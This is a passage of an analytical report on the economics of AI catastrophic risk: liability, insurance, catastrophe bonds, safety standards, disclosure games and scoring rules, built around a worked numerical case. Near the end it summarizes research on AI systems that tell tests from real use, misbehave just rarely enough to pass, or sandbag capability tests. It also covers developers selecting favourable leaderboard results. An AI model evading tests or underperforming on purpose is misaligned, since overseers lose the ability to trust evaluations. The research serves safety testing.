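| Developer | $300 million | $20 billion | 1.875% |
| Developer with a rival | $500 million | $20 billion | 3.125% |
| Developer with a rival and a government backstop above $10 billion | $500 million | $10 billion | 6.25% |

In the last row, the developer would refuse the safeguards even if it knew the model was dangerous, because a dangerous model has only a 5% chance of causing an incident. A rival could produce the same result without the backstop if the delay cost the developer more than $500 million, a quarter of the release's value.

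Much of this cost disappears if every developer has to wait, because a shared delay postpones their revenue without shifting it to a competitor. A company can therefore sensibly refuse to pause alone and still support a rule that makes everyone pause.

### When an evaluator raises the alarm

The evaluator doesn't buy safeguards. It decides whether to raise an alarm, for instance by telling the public that the model may be dangerous. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Silence has an expected cost of qM. The alarm is the better choice when

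q > F / (F + M)

Suppose an alarm always leads to safeguards. For society, a false alarm wastes $300 million. A miss saves that $300 million but allows $4 billion of expected harm that the safeguards would have prevented, for a net loss of $3.7 billion. Society therefore wants an alarm when the chance of danger is above 0.3/(0.3 + 3.7), or 7.5%. A miss costs the developer only $500 million, so its threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. Multiplying these thresholds by 5% gives the thresholds for buying safeguards, 0.375% and 1.875%. The evaluator puts the chance of danger at 20%, so society would want an alarm and the developer would not.

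The evaluator's stakes may differ from both the developer's and society's. A false alarm could lose it access to the developer's next model, and a miss could bring public blame. If the two would hurt it equally, its threshold is 50%, so it stays silent at an estimate of 20%. It speaks up at 20% only if a miss would hurt it more than four times as much as a false alarm, and its threshold matches society's only if a miss would hurt it a little over 12 times as much.

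A developer that makes access depend on goodwill can therefore discourage an evaluator from raising alarms without changing its beliefs. Blaming evaluators more for misses has the opposite effect but can go too far. An evaluator that feared a miss 99 times as much as a false alarm would raise an alarm at a 1% chance of danger, and people would soon stop listening.

The formula also assumes that somebody finds out whether the evaluator was right. Often nobody will, because even a dangerous model in the worked case has a 95% chance of causing no incident. A developer may then treat every alarm as false, while the evaluator faces blame only if an incident happens. With a 1% chance of an incident, the evaluator would speak up only if the blame would harm it more than 100 times as much as losing access.

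### Punitive damages for near misses

Legal scholars have proposed ways to make developers count the part of the loss they cannot pay. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which pay victims for the harm they suffered, but no court can collect them after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or stops the legal system from working. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse, and base the amount on the uninsurable risk the developer took.

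Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per life, the 8,100 expected deaths come to $81 billion.

In the worked case, the developer ignores $80 billion of the possible loss, which at a 1% probability is an expected $800 million. Suppose the model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, a small accident of the same kind that the developer can easily pay for. Punitive damages of $8 billion per near miss would cost the developer the same $800 million on average. If the safeguards also prevented 80% of near misses, they would save the developer $640 million in punitive damages and $160 million in ordinary damages, so it would buy them.

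The scheme depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of a near miss were only 2%, the damages for each one would have to be $40 billion, which the developer could not pay. On these numbers, near misses must be at least four times as likely as the incident itself. The scheme does not cover dangers that produce no near misses. Weil also wants the largest awards in cases where preventing the small accident would have helped to prevent the large one, since a developer could otherwise fix the small fault and leave the large one.

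A jury would have to estimate the risk, on which experts disagree deeply. Weil told AXRP that jury errors are tolerable if they aren't biased in one direction, because what matters is the average payment developers expect. That is a reasonable answer to random error, but it doesn't address a developer that sincerely believes the risk is a tenth as large and so expects to pay a tenth as often.

US law is a more immediate obstacle. Judges currently allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages. The recklessness requirement may also discourage testing, because a bad result that the developer ignored would be useful evidence of recklessness.

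One clear advantage of liability over detailed regulation is that the government needn't know how to make a model safe. Weil would leave that to the developers, who have most of the expertise. Weil also wants any new safety rules to state that they don't replace the right to sue.

### Making developers pay for each other

Friedman proposes that other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot. He takes the idea from US state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover a failed insurer's debts. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might approximate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

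Suppose four other developers, each able to pay $20 billion, must cover the damages that the developer in the worked case can't pay. The victims now receive the full $100 billion. The first developer's incentive stays the same, because it still pays the first $20 billion and the safeguards still save it only $160 million. But the safeguards also save each of the other four $160 million. They cost the first developer $140 million more than they save it, so any one of the other four would gain by paying the difference.

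Each rival would still prefer one of the others to pay. The rivals would also have to see enough of the developer's work to know whether the safeguards were real, and companies guard that information closely. Friedman expects them to negotiate safety agreements and outside audits, and suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that they can legally do so. His formula needs more work, because if it used only computing power, model size and revenue, installing the safeguards would not reduce a company's share.

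Friedman accepts that spreading the cost could encourage carelessness. His main defence is that rivals pay only after the responsible company has spent all its own money. He considers letting them pay earlier in some cases, for example if a company close to a safety breakthrough would otherwise fail, but this weakens the incentive to be careful. If rivals took over after the first $5 billion, the safeguards would be worth only $40 million to the developer. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans to limit this effect.

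### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Insurance could give a third party a financial interest in the estimate, if insurers sell it. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports. They found that insurers openly cover some risks, such as false output or a model's gradual loss of accuracy. Other losses may have "silent" cover under older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers explicitly exclude a third group, and a fourth falls outside conventional private insurance. The study records what insurers say they cover, which may differ from what they would pay. The researchers treat their count of openly covered risks as an upper limit.

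Leung and colleagues consider one risk in the fourth group new, the failure of a single model that many businesses depend on. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

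Existing policies have low limits. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. That is 0.25% of what the developer in the worked case could have to pay, and 0.05% of the full loss. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a cyber policy worth $5 million may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in the Journal article that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody offers it for these liabilities. The article doesn't give the premium for Munich Re's cover, so an outsider can't use the limit to work out what probability of loss the insurer assumes.

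By 2025, OpenAI had failed to buy as much insurance as it might need, according to a Financial Times report cited by EconoFact. EconoFact adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. Self-insurance could help to pay victims, but it doesn't involve an outside party with a reason to check the risk.

Meanwhile, insurers have been removing AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for much of the US market, released optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage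 from cover for a company's products and completed work. Hindustan Times reports that the office's parent company, Verisk, is considering more exclusions, including for AI agents.

W. R. Berkley proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The coverage gap* (aicentral). AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warned brokers that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most of their clients hadn't checked their cover.

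Insurers differ, however, in how they treat AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers stopped leaving AI unmentioned, with some explicitly covering it and others excluding it completely. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell plans to sell small and medium-sized US businesses a separate AI policy from January 2027, covering agents that exceed their authority or expose data. These products mostly serve businesses that use AI, so they do little for a developer facing a $100 billion claim.

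Brokers and policy analysts have objected to the exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called them a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants government action to build a stronger market. Opinions differ more on how much risk insurers have overlooked. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* describes a report, written partly by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, that calls the risks "largely unpriced". But the article adds that some people in the industry see such warnings as a way to sell new policies.

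### Can insurers make developers safer?

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers in other industries act as private regulators because safer customers mean lower premiums and fewer losses. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive. An insurer can also inspect a company, set conditions or refuse to cover it. Hindustan Times reports that insurers commonly base AI policies on simulated tests of how often a model makes errors, which amounts to an informal audit.

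Critics can also point to cases, which Trout recounts, where insurers charged too little to win market share, failed to control careless policyholders, and even encouraged them to tick boxes or hide information. Insurance also creates moral hazard, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's checks prevent more harm than the cover encourages. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the insured company's customers. Customers punish a company whose product harms them by buying less from it, which bystanders can't do.

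The amount of cover limits how much an insurer can influence the developer. With a $50 million policy and a 1% probability of an incident, the safeguards save the insurer an expected $400,000, so it could not offer a discount anywhere near the $140 million needed to persuade the developer to adopt them. It could make the safeguards a condition of the policy, but the developer would then go without insurance unless investors or the law required it.

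Compulsory insurance would remove that option. If the developer had to insure the whole $100 billion and the insurer believed the 1% estimate, the premium before costs and profit would be $1 billion without safeguards and $200 million with them. Spending $300 million on safeguards would therefore save the developer $800 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can see whether the safeguards are in place and believes the evaluator. If it used the developer's original 0.1% instead, the safeguards would save $80 million, less than they cost.

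It would also need more cover than insurers now sell. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. If the developer bought that much on top of its own $20 billion, the safeguards would save it $240 million in premiums and damages combined, which is less than they cost. It would need $17.5 billion of extra cover to break even.

Trout favours a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the leading developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market, though he states that it did not fund the research. A mutual would put the developers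 in charge of judging their own industry's risk, and they might all prefer a low estimate.

Insurance for executives could work differently, since it protects them from personal liability. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested an insurer might sometimes refuse this cover if staff had reported a safety problem internally. That would give executives a strong reason to fix problems they hear about, but also a reason to discourage reports.

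### Borrowing the money from investors

Catastrophe bonds raise money in advance from investors instead of insurers, and a trustee holds it for a few years. If a specified disaster happens, such as a hurricane above a certain strength, the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest. An AI risk bond would work the same way for harm from a developer's model. Victims could receive the money quickly, even if the developer went bankrupt.

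The interest rate would act as a public price for the risk. If a safe investment pays back r for each dollar and investors have a probability p of losing everything, risk-neutral investors need to be paid back r/(1 − p) for each dollar when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a one-year bond covered the $80 billion that the developer cannot pay and safe investments returned 4%. The extra interest would be about $840 million at a 1% probability of loss and about $170 million with safeguards, so the developer would have a good reason to buy them. Risk-averse investors would demand more interest. Under exponential utility, no interest rate would attract them above a certain probability of loss, because extra money adds less and less to their satisfaction.

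Under the proposal, the developer would choose which events trigger a payment, and investors would demand higher interest if it defined those events vaguely or too narrowly. Investors would rely on accredited auditors, who would certify the developer's risk management but could not predict incidents. A developer has little reason to issue an $80 billion bond voluntarily, because it would be paying to protect other people from losses it doesn't bear.

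Unlike an insurer that issues a hurricane bond, a developer that sells an AI bond can make the disaster more likely by cutting its safety spending after the sale. Investors could punish the developer only when it next needed to borrow.

### Requiring the safeguards directly

A government could avoid these problems by setting a minimum safety standard. The developer would then have to install the safeguards regardless of what it believed or stood to lose. But several companies often contribute to one AI product, and economic models give conflicting results on whether a weak standard makes the product safer.

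*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a company that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue. The creator then invests in safety, and the specialist adds more. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

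With an equal split and the simplest numbers, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. The creator earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, a profit of 0.1875. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49 and the creator adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49 itself and still makes a tiny profit. The creator's revenue falls to 0.245, but it spends nothing, so it is better off adding nothing, and the standard reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

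A weaker standard can do more damage. In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the creator to stop investing, so one just above 0.375 lowers safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard on the specialist backfires under every revenue split that gives both companies a share.

Setting standards for both companies can avoid the problem. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would like this arrangement even without a law, but the specialist would then save money by breaking its promise once the creator had invested.

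Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. He models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which pay for any accidents. A standard below the level these firms would choose anyway has no effect, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that adapt the model | Specialists that do not compete | Competing firms |
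| When the companies agree on payment | Before the model's creator invests | After the provider invests |
| Cost of adding safety | Square of the safety added | Proportional to the training data, which has diminishing effects |
| Effect of a weak standard on adapters alone | Can reduce safety | None |

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier study's simplified costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The timing of the payment agreement seems at least as important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the creator invests after its share of the revenue is fixed. Once a standard sets the final product's safety level, extra investment by the creator saves the specialist money but earns the creator nothing. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing and can charge for part of that saving. Which result applies may therefore depend on whether real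 contracts let a developer raise its price when it supplies a safer model.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes the firms using the model spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Friedman expects competition between developers to have the opposite effect. Tsoy's firms pay for their accidents, so greater safety lowers their costs and helps them compete, whereas in Friedman's account most of the harm from a developer's catastrophe can fall on other people.

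Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. He warns that a strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. His result is useful evidence about everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, but provides little evidence about a $100 billion incident. Requiring the safeguards against such an incident would give society an average net gain of $500 million if the evaluator's 1% estimate is right, but an average net loss of $220 million if the developer's 0.1% is right, so the regulator still has to decide whose estimate to believe.

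## When can a reported risk estimate be believed?

A regulator choosing between the developer's risk estimate of 0.1% and the evaluator's 1% has to consider what each gains by being believed. It can trust an interested party more if the report includes evidence that outsiders can check, and it can sometimes learn from what the party leaves out.

### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can't lie but can say as little as it likes. If it says "at least six", buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If it says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller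 therefore does best by stating the true number.

The same reasoning applies to risk. Suppose the developer in the worked case wants to insure against the $20 billion it could have to pay. Its test results put the chance that the model is dangerous at 4%, 20% or 36%. The insurer considers these equally likely, so its average estimate is still 20%. The insurer can verify any results the developer shows it, and charges the expected loss.

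| Chance that the model is dangerous | Chance of an incident | Premium if the insurer sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2% | $40 million |
| 20% | 1% | $200 million |
| 36% | 1.8% | $360 million |

If developers always kept quiet, they would all pay $200 million. But a developer with a 4% result would rather show it and pay $40 million. The insurer would then know that a silent developer had a result of 20% or 36%, and would charge the average of $280 million. A developer with a 20% result would then show it too, to pay $200 million instead. Only the 36% result is left, so silence costs $360 million. Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't require a disclosure law.

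Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker. The party can hide data but not falsify them. It discloses everything if disclosure costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect that something is missing. Otherwise it may show the favourable data and hide the rest.

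Disclosure can hurt an AI developer's business. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found informative, so a reader can't treat each redaction as an admission of danger. Grossman's result also assumes that buyers can easily check a claim after the sale, as they can by weighing a diamond, but nobody can check a 1% probability that way. A verified test result shows how the model performed in the test, and estimating the probability of harm from it still takes judgement.

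When a product's quality is hard to describe, Grossman suggests a warranty against a failure that anyone can see, such as a car breaking down. Buyers should suspect low quality if the seller offers less than full cover. But a developer with $20 billion can't fully cover a $100 billion loss however safe its model is, so buyers learn little about the model's safety when the developer offers less.

People may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants had private information that they could disclose to others. These senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough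 of silence. Professional reinsurers may do better, since those surveyed by Kunreuther and colleagues tended to refuse cover when they suspected that something important was missing. But serious AI incidents are rare, so anyone who misreads a developer's silence may not find out for years.

### When nobody knows whether a test took place

Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling can stop early if the audience doesn't know whether the other party has any information to disclose, because silence may mean either a bad result or no result.

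Suppose only half of the developers in the insurance example have test results, and the insurer can't tell which half. Developers with results of 4% or 20% still show them. Those that show nothing are now the untested developers, whose average chance of danger is 20%, and the tested developers with results of 36%. Untested developers outnumber tested ones three to one in this group, so its average chance of danger is 24% and the premium is $240 million. A developer with a 36% result saves $120 million by hiding it, and each untested developer pays $40 million more than its own risk warrants.

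A seller can also hide a bad result when tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test occasionally fails to give a clear answer. The seller announces high quality when the test finds it and otherwise stays silent, so buyers can't tell a bad product from one whose test was inconclusive, and they slightly overvalue the bad product.

More testing reduces the problem but does not remove it. If 90% of developers had results, an insurer would infer a 32% chance of danger from silence and charge a premium of $320 million, still below the $360 million warranted by the worst result. If the insurer could see which developers had run a test, even without seeing the results, it could charge the full $360 million to any that tested and said nothing. A public register of tests, with entries made before the results come in, would provide this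 information.

### Publishing the best of many results

A well-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. In the three months leading up to Meta's release of Llama 4 in 2025, the researchers observed 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

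The highest score tends to be too high even if every version is equally good, because each score includes some luck. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the best of 27 scores is on average about two standard errors too high, where a standard error is the typical size of the luck in one score.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, without telling the organisers, to see how much luck was involved. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

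The paper's simulations are less useful because it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Some of a winner's lead may also reflect higher quality. If the versions' true quality varied as much as the luck in their scores, about half of the winner's lead would come from quality.

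A high score can also mislead when a company has trained its model on similar questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the change brought limited benefits on other tasks. The higher score was therefore poor evidence of general ability.

Leaderboard scores measure how much users like a model's answers, but selection would distort safety tests in the same way. The test in the worked case catches 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Suppose the developer can run it several times, with independent errors, and needs to publish only one clean result.

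| Attempts allowed | Dangerous models that get a clean result | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 27% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 34% | 7.9% |
| 27 | 94% | 19.1% |

Society wants safeguards when the chance of danger is above 7.5%, so a clean result no longer justifies skipping them once the developer has four attempts. With 27 attempts, a clean result provides almost no information, because the chance of danger remains close to the 20% it was before any testing. Repeated runs of a real test would often miss the same fault, so a clean result would lose its value more slowly as the number of attempts grew.

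A regulator that knew the number of attempts could correct for it, and would be misled only if it mistook the best of 27 results for the result of a single attempt. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those for private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. For safety tests, publishing every result matters more than the limit, because a regulator that sees all the results can learn something from each extra attempt.

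### Designing a test to be passed

A developer that must publish every result may still be able to influence what the test can reveal. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied this problem in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, a sender chooses a test before knowing its result and must report the result. A receiver who knows how the test works updates its beliefs correctly and then acts. *Information Design*, by Bergemann and Morris, lists grade disclosure among the subjects to which economists have since applied such models.

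In the worked case, suppose a regulator will waive the safeguards if the chance that the model is dangerous is at most 7.5%. Without a test, the chance is 20%, so the regulator requires the safeguards. A test that is always accurate would pass the 80% of models that are safe.

The developer can do better by designing a test that passes every safe model and also some dangerous ones. Let x be the share of dangerous models that pass. The chance that a passing model is dangerous is then

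0.2x / (0.8 + 0.2x)

The developer raises x until this reaches 7.5%. Solving 0.2x = 0.06 + 0.015x gives x = 0.06/0.185, or 32.4%. The test then passes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.324 = 86.5% of all models. Nobody has lied, and the regulator knows exactly how lenient the test is, but it still waives the safeguards because 7.5% is within its limit.

At a 7.5% chance of danger, the expected harm from skipping the safeguards equals the money saved, so the test no longer makes society better off than if the regulator required the safeguards every time. The regulator could do better by announcing a stricter limit in advance. If it accepted at most a 1% chance of danger, the developer could let only 4% of dangerous models pass.

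| Test | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Value of the test to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the truth | 0% | 80% | $240 million |
| Designed for a 1% limit | 4.0% | 80.8% | $210 million |
| Designed for a 7.5% limit | 32.4% | 86.5% | Nothing |

This works only if the regulator sticks to the 1% limit. If a developer submitted a test that left a 5% chance of danger, the regulator would be tempted to waive the safeguards anyway, and developers who expected that would ignore the limit.

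The calculation assumes that the developer wants only to pass as often as possible. That isn't true of the original developer in the worked case if it accepts the evaluator's figures, because it would want safeguards on a model it knew to be dangerous. A developer would prefer the lenient test if it would refuse safeguards even when it knew the model was dangerous, as the one with a rival and a government backstop would. A developer's liability therefore affects both how much its tests reveal and how it responds to the results.

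### When words are the only evidence

Developers also make claims that nobody can verify, such as that their staff consider a risk "low". Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

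Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures how strict a model's safeguards should be. The developer knows the right level, while the regulator considers every level equally likely. The regulator chooses a level, and its loss is the square of its error. The developer always wants safeguards 0.2 less strict than the right level, and this difference is its bias.

Exact reports can't work here. If the regulator believed every number, a developer whose right level was 0.5 would report 0.3. If the regulator added 0.2 to each report to correct for this, the developer would subtract more.

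Crawford and Sobel proved that the developer can credibly say only which of a few ranges contains the truth. With a bias of 0.2, there can be at most two ranges. "Low" covers 0 to 0.9, and "high" covers 0.9 to 1. The regulator responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.45 for "low" and 0.95 for "high". If the right level is 0.9, the developer wants 0.7, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.9 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.9 it prefers the response to "high", because 0.45 is then further than 0.95 from the level it wants. The developer therefore has no reason to lie about the range.

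Within a range of width w, the regulator's average squared error is w²/12. Weighting each range by the probability that the truth falls in it gives an average loss of

(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 12 = 0.73 / 12 ≈ 0.061

With no message, the regulator would choose 0.5 and lose an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. Talking to the developer removes about a quarter of its loss. A smaller bias allows more ranges:

| Developer's bias | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish | Regulator's average loss |
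|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

These are the best outcomes available. Every case also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the reports, like the earlier one where every developer reports "low".

One explanation for verbal risk ratings, based on the model, is that a company may know more than the word "low" conveys, but outsiders would not believe a more precise statement. If so, a rule requiring a number would not help by itself, because the number would be no more credible than the word.

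This hurts the developer too. Its average loss is about 0.101 with two ranges, but would be 0.04 if it could commit to telling the truth. The earlier insurance example shows the same effect in dollars. A developer whose results put the chance of danger at 4%, 20% or 36% would rather skip the safeguards in all three cases, because its own threshold is 37.5%. If the regulator couldn't verify those results, the developer would always say "low". The regulator would then learn nothing, keep its estimate of 20% and require safeguards even for the 4% model. Verifiable results would save the developer of that model $300 million. A careful company therefore has a financial reason to make its evidence checkable. Where that is impossible, penalties for false reports or a neutral party that adds noise to the messages can sometimes help.

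### When the AI system responds to the test

The analysis so far assumes that an AI system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should not take this for granted. An AI system may act as if it has goals and knows that people are testing it. This matters even if the system isn't conscious. The cars in Volkswagen's emissions scandal, for example, ran software that recognised a test and cut emissions during it.

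Kovařík and colleagues examine how this affects a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant before using it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write code with security holes. The company releases it only if it passes every test.

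If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random in 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests. If it passed them all, the odds that it was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

The argument is much weaker if the assistant adjusts its behaviour to the company's rule. Suppose it can't distinguish tests from real work and gains nothing from behaving well in use or from being withheld. Its best strategy is to misbehave in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it would write an average of 10 insecure programs in 10,000 uses. By Bayes' rule, an assistant with a perfect record has about a 27% chance of being misaligned. The tests still help, because they catch most misaligned assistants and force the rest to behave well nearly all the time.

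If the assistant can always tell a test from real work, a perfect test record is no evidence of how it will behave after release. The record can be almost as uninformative if the assistant can only sometimes tell. Kovařík and colleagues show that in some cases a misaligned system passes every test and still has a good chance of doing harm later, so adding tests makes no difference. Tests can also detect only the kinds of harm that the evaluator can recognise.

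*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related result for tests of dangerous abilities. In its model, a rational system that faces a safety threshold underperforms while people are testing it. The paper proposes a statistical method for distinguishing this from real inability. Both papers imply that bad results are more trustworthy than good ones, because a system that completes a dangerous task must be able to do it, but one that fails may still have the ability.

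Kovařík and colleagues conclude that evaluators should design tests to withstand strategic behaviour unless they have compelling evidence that a system cannot behave strategically and that training has not produced behaviour with the same effect. They also want anyone who bases a safety case on tests to state its assumptions as a formal game, so that others can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. They warn against taking their simple models too literally. Some critics might object that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, and others that testing will eventually fail against very capable systems and create false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for the second view far from conclusive and want more research on both.

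In the worked case, a clean test result supports skipping the safeguards only if the test misses no more than 32.4% of dangerous models. Suppose some dangerous models always behave well under test, and the test catches 90% of the others. The test then reaches that limit when the well-behaved models make up about a quarter of all dangerous models. An evaluator that can't rule out a share that large should keep the safeguards even after a clean result. Hidden tests and repeated tests after release may lower the share, but running more of the same test does not.

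## Can payments make risk estimates truthful?

A regulator that can't check a developer's risk estimate can try to make honesty the most profitable choice. One way is to use a scoring rule, a formula that sets what forecasters are paid or charged based on the probability they reported and what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to earn at least as much by reporting what they believe as by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if they expect to earn more.

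The Brier score charges the square of the forecaster's error. Let p be the reported probability of an incident and q the probability the forecaster believes. The charge is (1 − p)² if the incident happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected charge is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so the honest report has the lowest expected charge.

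The logarithmic score charges −ln(p) if the incident happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper, but penalizes overconfidence more heavily. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because the charge grows without limit as the reported probability of the actual outcome approaches zero.

Some plausible scoring formulas are not proper. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that a gambling-style score seismologists had used can favour a worse forecast over the true probabilities. They also showed that the Brier score penalises forecasters only lightly for dismissing rare events. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of zero gets a better average score than any forecast above 2%.

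### The size of the payments

In the worked case, a developer that believes the evaluator's 1% estimate gains $140 million by avoiding the safeguards. To deter a false report, a scoring rule has to make it cost the developer at least that much. The table assumes that the developer reports 0.1%.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the false report on a $1 billion scale | $81,000 | $14 million |
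| Scale needed to cancel the $140 million gain | $1.7 trillion | $10 billion |
| Charge after an incident, at that scale, if the developer had honestly reported 1% | $1.7 trillion | $46 billion |

Even the logarithmic charge is more than twice the developer's $20 billion, all of which it would already owe to victims. Deterring a subtler lie takes an even larger scale. If the regulator requires safeguards when reported risk exceeds 0.375%, the developer can report a figure just below that, which costs it only $3.6 million on a $1 billion logarithmic scale. Cancelling the gain from this lie would take a scale of about $39 billion.

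Capping the charge at what the developer can pay removes the incentive to report small risks honestly. *AlphaBet* (2026), which uses scoring rules to train AI forecasters, shows that a logarithmic score cut off below some probability stops rewarding honesty below that probability. With a $10 billion scale and a $20 billion cap, the cutoff is 13.5%. A developer that believed the risk was lower than that would do best to report zero.

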